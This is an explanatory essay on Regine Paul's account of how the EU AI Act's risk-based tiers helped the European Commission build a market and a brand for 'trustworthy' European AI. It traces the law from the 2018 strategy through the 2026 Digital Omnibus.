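# Regine Paul's account of risk-based regulation and market-making in the EU AI Act

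## The question Paul asked and the theory behind the answer

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and attaches heavier duties to the riskier ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amended and adopted it, and it entered into force in August 2024. In the view of Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen in Norway, sorting AI by risk helped the Commission create the market it wanted to regulate, a common European market for AI that could compete with the United States and China on a reputation for trustworthiness. Her explanation differs from the usual reason for such a design, which is that a regulator should spend its effort where the danger is greatest.

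Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence “trusted throughout the world”*, asks why the idea of risk appealed so strongly to the Commission. Her article appeared online in December 2023, the same month Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the law. This account of the article is based on its abstract and published summaries.

### The tiers and who drew them

The Act has four tiers.

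| Tier | What the law requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly for it in unrelated matters |
| High-risk AI systems | The provider must meet set requirements, such as documentation, data quality and human oversight, before selling the system | Software that ranks job applicants |
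| Systems with transparency duties | People must be able to tell that they face a machine or machine-made content | Chatbots, deepfakes |
| Everything else | Almost nothing new | Spam filters |

Lawmakers later added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The risk tiers apply mostly to uses. The law lists these uses rather than identifying high-risk ones with a formula that multiplies the probability of harm by its severity.

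This scheme had an early advantage because the Commission drew it up. For most EU laws, only the Commission can make a proposal, and although Parliament and Council may rewrite it, they begin from its text and categories. The Commission also looks after the single market, the EU's area of free movement for goods, services, capital and people, where differing national rules count as barriers. If Germany and France required different certificates for recruitment software, a firm selling in both countries would have to prepare its product twice.

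### Why regulators like risk

Paul studied risk analysis in European public administrations before she turned to AI. Risk analysis means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, then using the result to decide where and how firmly to act. In *Analyse and rule?*, Paul (2020) sorted officials' reasons for adopting risk analysis into three ideal types: solving problems, defending their legitimacy and gaining power. She expected the motives to be mixed in practice, in proportions that vary with the institution. In the AI article, she treats problem-solving and legitimacy-seeking as the standard explanations and finds that neither fully accounts for the Commission's choice.

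On the problem-solving view, officials have a goal and a limited budget, and they use analysis to screen their options before they decide. *Risk and the limits of governance* (Rothstein, Borraz and Huber, 2013) describes the premise that no government can prevent every bad outcome, so a sensible one sets priorities. Britain took this approach furthest. A 2005 parliamentary review urged regulators to concentrate their resources where the need was greatest, and since 2008 a statutory code has required them to increase their interventions in proportion to the risk. Anyone who holds this view would expect risk analysis to flourish where civil servants are open to scientific expertise and used to evaluating policy, and would expect stricter rules for greater dangers.

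But risk-based regulation spread unevenly, which would be unexpected if it were simply the more rational method. Rothstein and colleagues found that it had taken over much of British regulation but played a much smaller role in France and Germany. They traced the difference to how each country's institutions identify and accept failure.

The legitimacy explanation starts from the threats that regulators themselves face. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, distinguish societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator or the standing of its methods. Demands for transparency and accountability expose the limits of what regulation can achieve, which creates institutional risks. Framing regulation in terms of "risk" helps regulators manage these, because it lets them acknowledge in advance that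 they will not prevent all harm. For example, if a low-priority factory burns down, an inspectorate that ranked factories by risk can use the ranking to justify having given that factory less attention.

On this account, one would expect a regulator to adopt risk analysis when it faces scandal, budget cuts or rivals for its mandate. Paul cites the historian Theodore Porter's example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned canals and levees. It adopted cost-benefit analysis in the nineteenth century because Congress, the courts and competing departments doubted its judgement. A regulator's motives can also change over time. Britain's Health and Safety Executive took up risk analysis in the late 1980s to keep the cost of safety measures in proportion to their benefit. Under later austerity, it used the same framework to limit what others could blame it for.

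Both explanations partly fit the Commission. Paul's 2020 review cites Claudio Radaelli, a scholar of regulatory impact assessment, for the view that the Commission uses rigorous-looking analysis to defend its proposals against aggressive stakeholders, and AI policy has plenty of those. Each explanation also seems to leave something out, although this is an inference from Paul's abstract. She describes the bans as a response to deep conflicts of value, and a moral prohibition is an odd result for a method that weighs likelihood against cost. The need for legitimacy would explain why the Commission wanted a defensible way of ordering the field, but not why that ordering became the trademark of a European industry, since any respectable method would have protected the officials.

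Power-seeking, the remaining motive in the 2020 typology, comes closer. Officials at the centre of a divided system can use a shared method of analysis to steer people they cannot command. In Paul's reading, the Commission did this in flood policy and border control, where member states kept the formal power to decide. A 2007 EU framework introduced a common model for analysing flood risk and presented it as a neutral technique, yet French and German policy moved from building defences against every flood to managing a risk that they partly accepted. In a blog post also titled *Analyse and rule?*, which introduces her 2021 book on the subject, Paul adds that the influence ran in more than one direction. German state ministries used the same flood maps to push responsibility for low risks down to municipalities and private owners, and to hold the national government to account for the cost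 of guarding against high ones.

The 2020 article also seems to contain an early version of the argument about AI. In it, Paul draws on two histories of measurement. Alain Desrosières connected the rise of *Statistik* in Germany, then divided into more than 300 states, with the wish for a common market and a unified nation. James Scott similarly argued that the metre, by replacing varied local measures in post-revolutionary France, made both a wider market and a more centralised administration possible. In both cases, officials who wanted a large market first needed common categories to describe it.

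### How a description becomes a market

To apply this thought to AI, Paul uses Cultural Political Economy, which studies how shared meanings and economic structures shape each other. Jessop (2004) made an early case for the approach in *Critical Semiotic Analysis and Cultural Political Economy*, using the "knowledge-based economy" as an example. The phrase describes a kind of economy, but it also became what Jessop calls a master discourse, a story around which growth strategies took shape at several levels. Sum and Jessop (2015) developed the approach at book length in *Towards a Cultural Political Economy*, through seven case studies.

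This line of work risks what Staricco, in *Putting culture in its place*, calls culturalism, which means treating every economic fact as if it were only a matter of culture. Sum and Jessop want to avoid this by using the study of meaning to deepen the critical study of the economy, not replace it. The same caution applies to AI. The Commission cannot create a market just by describing one, because its words don't change the capital, chips and customers that European firms and their American and Chinese competitors have.

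Paul's argument relies on two terms from this literature, semiosis and structuration. The world is too complicated for anyone to act on without simplifying it. Semiosis, the making of meaning, is one way to do this. People select a few of the many possible descriptions and repeat them. Structuration turns such descriptions into rules and institutions that limit what actors can do. The process can then loop, because a rule in force makes the description behind it look like fact.

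The coronavirus maps of 2020, which Paul uses to introduce her book, are a simple example. Every week the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control coloured the regions of Europe red, orange or green. Colouring a region red is semiosis, because it condenses a mass of infection data into one word. Structuration occurs when a government restricts travel from red regions but not green ones, so that families and hotels must plan around the colour. This second step was not automatic, because the mapmakers could only hope that governments would act on the maps.

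The same steps apply to software that ranks job applicants (the example is not Paul's). Before any law, people could describe it as office statistics, a way to save time or a threat to equal treatment. In the semiosis step, the Commission described it as high-risk AI, in the same class as systems that score borrowers or mark exams, though it may share little with them technically. In the structuration step, the Act requires the developer to document the software, check its data and provide for human oversight before selling it, and the buyer can ask to see the proof. The outcome is a new category of goods, "high-risk AI that meets EU requirements", which a firm in Lisbon can offer in Helsinki on the same terms as at home.

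For this reason Paul calls the politics of risk performative, meaning that its descriptions help to bring about what they describe. She finds that the bans and the controls on high-risk systems together allow the Commission "in the first place" to fashion the trademark it desired, "cutting-edge AI … trusted throughout the world". She argues that sorting AI by risk is what makes it possible to speak of a trustworthy European AI industry at all, not just a way for the Commission to advertise one that already existed.

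### The competition state

To explain why the Commission would want a market of that kind, Paul's work on AI draws on a theory of the state. In *Paradoxes of the Competition State*, Cerny (1997) argued that globalisation turns nation-states into competition states, which direct their policy towards success in world markets. He held that, rather than shrink, such states may have to intervene and regulate more in the name of competitiveness.

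Cerny and Evans, in *New Labour, Globalization, and the Competition State*, contrast the competition state with the welfare state of the post-war decades. In their account, the welfare state sheltered important parts of economic life from market forces, while the competition state embraces openness and uses its powers to make the domestic economy competitive abroad, sometimes by forcing reluctant firms to give up their cartels. Cerny and Evans argue that a state that puts competitiveness first weakens the sense of solidarity that gave it its deeper legitimacy. Cerny (2010), in *The competition state today*, adds that the change creates winners, who can organise across borders, and losers, who face unemployment and lower incomes.

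Paul brings this perspective to AI in *The Politics of Regulating Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a chapter in a handbook she co-edited. She objects that parts of the research on AI regulation are narrow and rather apolitical because they treat regulation as applied ethics or as "rational" intervention against risk, and neglect what scholars had already learned from nanotechnology and aviation. She draws her examples from documents and interviews she collected on how the Commission presents the AI Act and tries to put it into effect.

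Cerny's theory fits the AI Act imperfectly. His competition state exposes its economy to the world market, whereas the Act sets conditions of entry for both foreign and European firms. His 1997 paradox, that the pursuit of competitiveness can produce more regulation, fits well. Paul also sees the EU in other roles. Her research profile on the University of Bergen's page *Regine Paul* lists "competition state" alongside several other identities, including a normative power for democracy and fundamental rights and a "dominant data colonialist", and raises the question of how they have jointly shaped the EU's regulation of AI. Her encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence* (Paul 2026) likewise describes states as trying to relieve the gravest social risks of AI while using investment and regulation to compete. Her argument is therefore compatible with the Commission having been sincerely concerned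 about safety.

### The evidence, and two qualifiers

For her qualitative study, Paul analysed policy documents and interviewed experts. According to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*, the interviewees came from the Commission and its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers the Commission set up in 2018. The university also calls the method interpretivist, meaning that she studies the material to learn how those involved made sense of what they were doing.

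This kind of method suits a claim about meaning. Interviews are a useful check on the documents, because the Commission may promise competitiveness in a paper simply to win over ministers of industry. The method is less good at separating causes. To show that the Commission chose risk for the sake of the market, it would help to have a comparable technology for which it wanted a market but which it regulated in some other way. Paul says only that the use of risk analysis "enables" the trademark, so the Commission may have adopted the risk tiers for several reasons and found them useful for this one.

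She also hedges when she describes the rules themselves. She calls the Commission's approach "nominally" risk-based and says it controls high-risk systems tightly "at least discursively", meaning in the way it talks about them. This suggests, though she does not say so in her abstract, that she doubts whether the strictness of the rules really follows the level of risk, and whether the controls are as tight as they sound. The 2021 proposal gave grounds for such doubt, because it would have let most providers of the listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance. But she may have hedged only because the Act was still a draft during her research, and nobody could yet say how tightly it would control anything. If she does doubt the rules, the reputation for trustworthy AI depended at first on how strict they sounded, and a firm could benefit from it before any authority had inspected a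 system.

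## How the Commission joined trust, risk and competitiveness, 2018 to 2021

The phrase "trusted throughout the world" in Paul's title comes from an April 2019 Commission document. In February 2020, the Commission proposed to regulate AI by risk. It therefore knew what reputation it wanted for European AI before it chose the method that, in Paul's account, made that reputation possible.

### The wish for a European brand

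The European Commission's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, appeared in April 2018 and emphasized Europe's weakness. Private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, against €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission warned that without more investment, the EU could become a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere. It also cited Europe's research laboratories, robot makers and law as strengths. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was due to take effect a month later. The Commission called it a major step for building trust and argued that technology based on the Union's values gave Europe a "competitive edge".

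At this stage the Commission promised ethics guidelines and a review of the existing rules on product safety and liability. It had no plan for a law on AI. It mentioned risks, such as biased decisions and criminal use, but did not sort AI systems by risk.

In December 2018, the European Commission argued in its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that societies need trust before they will accept and use AI, and that regulators have a duty to remove the obstacles that fragmented markets create. The annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), sets out the ambition for Europe to lead the world in "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". Officials from the member states, Norway and Switzerland had prepared the plan with the Commission over the previous six months, so national governments helped shape the vocabulary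 that Paul treats as the Commission's own.

The Commission's advisers, the High-Level Expert Group (AI HLEG), did the same in draft ethics guidelines that month. They argued that an ethical approach would win users' trust, widen the use of AI and so allow "responsible competitiveness". They also hoped that ethics would inspire a unique European brand of AI. In the final version, delivered in March 2019, the group said that trustworthy AI should comply with the law, fulfil ethical principles and be robust. From this it derived seven requirements, which were not binding. People should keep control of an AI system (human oversight). The system should be secure and reliable (technical robustness), protect personal data, show how it reaches decisions (transparency), treat people fairly, and take account of society and the environment. Somebody should be answerable for its results.

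The Commission welcomed the guidelines in April 2019 in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the source of Paul's quotation. The Commission wrote that by striving for AI people could trust, Europe would protect the values its societies hold. European industry would also gain "a distinctive trademark", a name for leading the field in advanced AI that could be "trusted throughout the world".

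This is good evidence for the goal that Paul describes, because the Commission openly wanted a brand. But it named ethics as the means, and risk played a smaller part. The Commission wanted developers to assess the possible risks of their systems and to apply the seven requirements in proportion to a system's impact, but it did not sort systems into classes. For example, a program that suggests an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses cancer, so it could be supervised less closely. The link between risk and the trademark is Paul's own, and the evidence for it has to come from what the Commission did next.

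### Why the Commission turned to risk

A voluntary checklist is a weak basis for a brand because buyers cannot easily tell firms that follow it from firms that only claim to. The Commission instead justified going further with feedback from more than 350 organisations that had tested the checklist in the second half of 2019. The feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission's new president, Ursula von der Leyen, had also promised a coordinated European approach to the human and ethical implications of AI. In February 2020 the Commission put its options out for consultation in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*.

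The Commission's economic concerns remained. It now gave the 2016 investment figures as single numbers: €3.2 billion in Europe, about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. These are the top of the earlier range for Europe and the bottom of the ranges for the other two. They put North American investment at just under four times Europe's, whereas the opposite ends of the ranges would have put it at nearly eight times. The Commission therefore presented the smallest gap the ranges allowed, even if it was using the gap to justify its policy.

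The Commission then connected the gap to trust, writing that a lack of trust was a main factor holding back the use of AI, along with a lack of investment and skills. It argued that a clear legal framework would make consumers and businesses more confident, so they would take up AI faster and European industry would grow stronger. The Commission cited no evidence at this point for the first step, and its own figures suggest another obstacle. According to its 2018 strategy, only 10% of small and medium-sized firms used big data analytics, and only one in five was highly digitised. A firm with no usable data has little reason to buy AI, however much it trusts the product. This is a bigger problem for anyone who defends the law as a way to speed up adoption than it is for Paul, because an inaccurate description can still guide policy.

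The Commission also feared that member states would act first. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had called for five levels of regulation, from none for the most harmless systems to a complete ban for the most dangerous. Denmark had launched a prototype of a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certificate for AI. The European Commission argued that differing national rules would hinder firms that wanted to sell across the single market.

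The German scheme shows that the idea of risk tiers was already circulating in the largest member state before the Commission adopted it and moved it to EU level, where it could serve a common market. This fits Paul's theory, in which people select among available descriptions. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that officials in a hurry borrowed a respectable model.

The Commission justified its choice of a risk-based approach by appealing to proportionality. It wanted rules that worked without placing an excessive burden on firms, especially small ones, and it addressed competitiveness by limiting that burden. This justification is very close to the problem-solving account of regulation that Paul finds insufficient.

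### The two criteria of 2020

Under the White Paper, an AI application would count as high-risk if it met two criteria. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors. Second, the use itself had to be risky, because many uses are harmless even in a risky sector. The Commission suggested judging this by the effect on people: whether a system could change someone's legal position, cause injury, death or significant damage, or have effects that people could not reasonably avoid.

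The Commission would treat some uses as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. It proposed no bans, but announced a European debate on which circumstances, if any, might justify remote biometric identification in public places.

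High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission suggested a voluntary label for all other systems. Firms could choose to meet the same or similar requirements for these systems and receive a quality mark to show customers that they were trustworthy.

The label is some of the best evidence for Paul's reading. These products did not pose enough risk to justify mandatory rules under the Commission's own test, but the Commission still thought it worth creating a mark of trust for them. A regulator that only wanted to focus on the greatest dangers would have had little reason to set up such a scheme, let alone enforce it.

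### The proposal of 2021

On 21 April 2021 the Commission published its draft regulation with a revised Coordinated Plan and an explanatory communication, *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the communication it finally joined all three ideas in one sentence, saying that risk-based legislation would earn people's trust, and so increase the use of AI and boost Europe's competitiveness. In the press announcement, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Commission said it aimed to turn Europe into "the global hub for trustworthy" AI. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, made the same connection in a statement republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles, arguing that by setting the standards, the EU could open the way to ethical technology worldwide and stay competitive.

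The main legal basis was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the single market works. A second article, on data protection, supported the rules on biometric identification. The use of Article 114 does not prove a market motive, because the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. Even a Commission concerned only with discrimination would probably have had to write about fragmented markets to get a law this broad.

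The draft dropped the test of sector and use in favour of a list. According to the European Commission, a system's class depended on its intended purpose and on how severe and how probable the harm was. In practice, a developer would look the purpose up in an annex covering eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply
- education
- employment
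- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

A second route covered AI used as a safety component in products that already needed an outside check, such as certain machines and medical devices. The Commission could later add new uses to the annex, but only within the eight areas.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider would have to put it through a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that a product meets the legal requirements. The provider would then attach the CE mark, which manufacturers already put on toys and machines, and could sell the system anywhere in the EU. Codes of conduct replaced the voluntary label for low-risk systems, and the brand became a compulsory mark for high-risk ones.

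In the memorandum that accompanied the draft, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4% of its price. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, and users of the system might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. In its impact assessment, a study of the draft's likely effects, the Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. If that was right, at least 85% of European AI applications would avoid the law's main costs while still benefiting from any reputation it earned. The estimate fits Paul's argument well, although a regulator concerned only with proportionality would have welcomed it too.

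The draft would also have banned general-purpose social scoring by public authorities, and systems that cause physical or psychological harm by manipulating people subliminally or exploiting their vulnerabilities. It would have stopped the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions that a law would have to authorise. The Commission justified the bans by saying that these uses went against the Union's values or violated fundamental rights.

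### Three systems under both schemes

The differences between 2020 and 2021 are easiest to see in particular systems. The European Commission used the first two below as examples in the White Paper. The White Paper does not mention the third, social scoring, so applying its criteria there takes some guesswork.

| System | White Paper, 2020 | Draft regulation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment scheduler | Risky sector, harmless use: not high-risk | Not on the list: no new requirements |
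| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk by exception, in any sector | High-risk by listing |
| Social scoring by a public authority | Probably high-risk, and so allowed on conditions | Banned |

The scheduler meets the first 2020 criterion because healthcare is a risky sector, but it fails the second because a flaw in it would normally cause only inconvenience. It also falls outside the eight areas in the 2021 draft. The result could change if the hospital bought a version that ranked patients by medical urgency. A mistake could then injure someone, which would meet the second 2020 criterion, and the software might be high-risk under the 2021 draft as a medical device.

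The recruitment tool would often have failed the first criterion. A furniture maker that uses software to rank applicants, for example, doesn't work in a dangerous sector. The Commission made an exception because jobs matter so much to individuals and the EU already had laws on equality in employment. It didn't estimate how often such software goes wrong. A year later, recruitment software was an ordinary entry on the list rather than an exception.

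A city might use social scoring to decide who gets public housing, by scoring residents on their behaviour. Under the Commission's 2020 criteria, this system would have been high-risk if the law had listed that part of the public sector, because the score seriously affects people's rights and they can't easily avoid it. The vendor could then have sold it after meeting the requirements. Data-protection and equality law might still have stopped the city from using it, but the new AI rules would not have. Fourteen months after setting out these criteria, the Commission proposed to ban such systems.

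The Commission justified this change by redescribing social scoring as an offence against European values, not by making a new estimate of likelihood or damage, and on that basis excluded it from the market altogether. Paul's terms, semiosis for the description and structuration for the rule that follows, fit this case better than any calculation of risk. The limits of the rule also depended on how the description was worded. Because the draft prohibited scoring by public authorities, the ban would not have covered a private company that scored its customers. The company would have faced the high-risk requirements only if its purpose was on the list, as judging creditworthiness was.

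### Which ethical demands became rules

The Commission was similarly selective with the seven requirements of 2019. Human oversight and technical robustness were carried almost unchanged into the White Paper and then into the draft regulation. Transparency became a duty to document the system and inform its users. Privacy and non-discrimination were kept partly as requirements on data. None of the binding requirements covered societal and environmental well-being, and the draft left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes.

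The demands that survived mostly concern things a developer can build into a product and someone can check before it is sold. Testing a single recruitment tool cannot show whether such tools are good for society as a whole. This selection suits a market in certified goods, as Paul's theory would predict. But the EU had regulated machines and toys this way for decades, so habit may explain the selection as well as any ambition for AI does.

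### Rights alongside the market

The documents contain plenty of support for a rights motive, and they discuss rights and harms much more fully than promoting European industry would require. In 2018 the Commission tied its ethical and legal framework to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the passage on the brand, it called respect for fundamental rights "essential in itself" before turning to competitive advantage. The White Paper gives a long account of possible harms. It cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showing that some facial-analysis programs made few errors in determining the gender of lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women. It also warns that people may be unable to find out how a system reached a decision against them, and so may be unable to challenge it in court.

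In 2019 the Commission maintained that competitiveness and trust must start from the same values and reinforce each other. Anyone who believes this can sincerely give both reasons for every rule, so counting the passages that cite each reason will not show which came first. Cases where the two goals diverge are more useful. The voluntary label was meant to bring commercial value where there was little danger to rights. The limits on police facial recognition protected rights by closing part of a market to both European and foreign sellers.

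The change in conformity assessment is harder to explain. In 2020 the European Commission suggested that bodies designated by the member states could carry out the assessments, arguing that independent checks would increase trust. The 2021 draft required an outside body for only one listed use, remote biometric identification. Independent checks would have protected people better and, by the Commission's own reasoning, strengthened the brand. But they would have cost firms more, and the Commission had promised to keep the burden on firms to a minimum.

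## What became of the market plan, 2021 to 2026

In November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission published its draft, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft classed AI systems by their intended purpose, but the language model behind ChatGPT had no single purpose. It could write a birthday poem, summarise a contract or compare job applicants. Parliament and Council, still working on the law, had to decide who should be responsible for what such a model does.

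### A chapter for models

Lawmakers could apply the existing tiers in two ways, neither of them good. If they regulated only the finished product, a small firm that built recruitment software on another company's model would have to vouch for training data it had never seen. If they treated the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it for recruitment, using it to write a birthday poem would be subject to the same requirements as using it to rank job applicants. The Commission's estimate that few AI applications would be high-risk would then no longer hold.

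Parliament and Council instead wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview that its research service updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The political scientist Ben Crum describes the duties in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025). Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish technical information. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find and keep track of serious incidents. The threshold for systemic risk is currently 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic used in training.

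This chapter still uses the word "risk", but its threshold measures the size of a training run, not who will use the model or for what. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, supervises the models almost alone. Crum sees two competing strategies in the law and thinks either could come to dominate. Strict control of models might remove many dangers before anyone builds a product on them, or control of products might end up determining what model developers can do.

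The chapter also fits awkwardly into a market for certified goods, because high-risk systems will carry the CE mark but models have no equivalent. A developer can sign a code of practice, which the Commission presents as a practical way to comply. But as the European Parliament's research service points out, only harmonised standards give a firm the legal presumption that it complies. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for models.

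### More bans, and a way off the list

Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as adopted, gives the law's purposes as the functioning of the internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI, followed by a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

Lawmakers doubled the number of bans from four to eight. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, lists the additions:

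- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics

They also dropped the words that had limited the ban on social scoring to public authorities, so the ban can now apply to a private company that scores its customers.

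Lawmakers kept the eight areas of the high-risk list but added uses within them. Emotion recognition is now high-risk where the law does not ban it. A call centre may not normally use it to read its employees' moods, but may use it on callers if the system meets the high-risk requirements. The law treats the two cases differently because an employee can't easily refuse.

The most important change for firms was a new exemption. Under the rules reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also do at least one of the following: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A system that profiles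 people, by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, always remains high-risk. Software that converts CVs to a common format could therefore be exempt, but software that scores the applicants would remain high-risk.

This partly restores the White Paper's second criterion, that the use itself be risky, but the provider now makes the judgement. It must record its reasons before it sells the system, enter the system in an EU database and show the record to the authorities on request. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026. In May it was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

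The book chapter *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* describes a Union that wanted a competitive single market while showing its commitment to its values, and questions whether the law will meaningfully protect the people AI affects.

### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness requested by the Commission. He linked Europe's slow growth to its weakness in digital technology. Although the Commission had presented regulation as a source of competitiveness, Draghi, who praised the aims of the Act, warned that complicated and overlapping rules could hold back European AI firms.

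The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, says European policymakers increasingly assumed that growth depended on investing in AI and using it in traditional industries. It counts Draghi's recommendations among the initiatives that pushed in this direction. Crum reports that Donald Trump's government sided closely with American technology firms against EU digital rules, and that European companies and politicians sent similar signals. By the summer of 2025 the Commission was considering pausing the Act's implementation.

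Raluca Csernatoni (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, argued that the turn to deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of norms. To build technological sovereignty, she recommended more investment and European digital infrastructure, along with regulation of AI with both civilian and military uses.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package to simplify digital law. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), the amendments are meant to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. The Council agreed on 29 June. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital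 Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the law firm A&O Shearman. Most of the high-risk requirements would otherwise have begun to apply six days later.

### What the Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is now binding law. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the start dates for the original bans and the rules on AI models.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the Omnibus |
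|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
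| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. But as of December 2026, no provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, and the class of certified goods at the centre of the 2021 plan exists only in the text of the Act.

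Some products may stay uncertified for longer. If a firm sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, the Omnibus lets the firm keep selling that model without certification until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that reaches private employers in November 2027 could compete with certified tools for years. But developers update software often, so this advantage may be brief.

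Lawmakers gave three practical reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, but were still developing the rest.

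Lawmakers moved the dates because standards were missing, but that does not explain the permanent changes. The Omnibus narrows the term "safety component", which is used to decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The term now excludes software that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Firms must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently. Providers that use the exemption from the high-risk list must still register, but they can submit less information. The Omnibus also extends various forms of relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

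Lawmakers justified these changes by citing lower costs and clarity, as well as competitiveness and innovation in a passage on firms that must follow several product laws at once. The Commission had used the idea of risk in 2021 to bring products under new rules. Lawmakers now also used it to justify taking some out, arguing that the old definition of a safety component could make more systems high-risk than a risk-based approach justified.

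The Omnibus loosens some rules but also bans tools meant to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, so the provider of a general-purpose system can break the law without intending that use. Lawmakers justified the ban as protecting the dignity and safety of victims, especially women and children, and gave no economic reason for it.

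They also gave the AI Office more power. It now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the model, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. If an independent firm builds a recruitment tool on such a model, a national authority still supervises the tool.

### Too little relief, or too much

Businesses told the EU that they were preparing for requirements whose technical details did not yet exist, and that some would have to prove the same thing under two laws. For example, a manufacturer of AI-controlled machines faced both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus addressed this overlap by moving machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime. The Commission must now write equivalent safeguards into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

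Some critics of the Act think these changes are far too small. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU overregulates AI and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly give the EU more time. The dates partly support her, since most firms with a product on the list will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as they would have faced sixteen months earlier.

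Trade unionists object from the other side. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows why. They want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy such machines. They write that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards until the new machinery rules arrive, but that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee.

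The Omnibus requires the machinery safeguards to apply on the same day as the rules for AI in other products, so machine workers should not wait longer than patients who depend on AI in medical devices. Both groups will wait a year longer than under the 2024 Act. The forklift's brake would still count as a safety component under the new definition, since its purpose is to prevent injury. The unionists fear further narrowing and worry that the Commission may not carry over the protections in full.

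### Trust, sales and imitation

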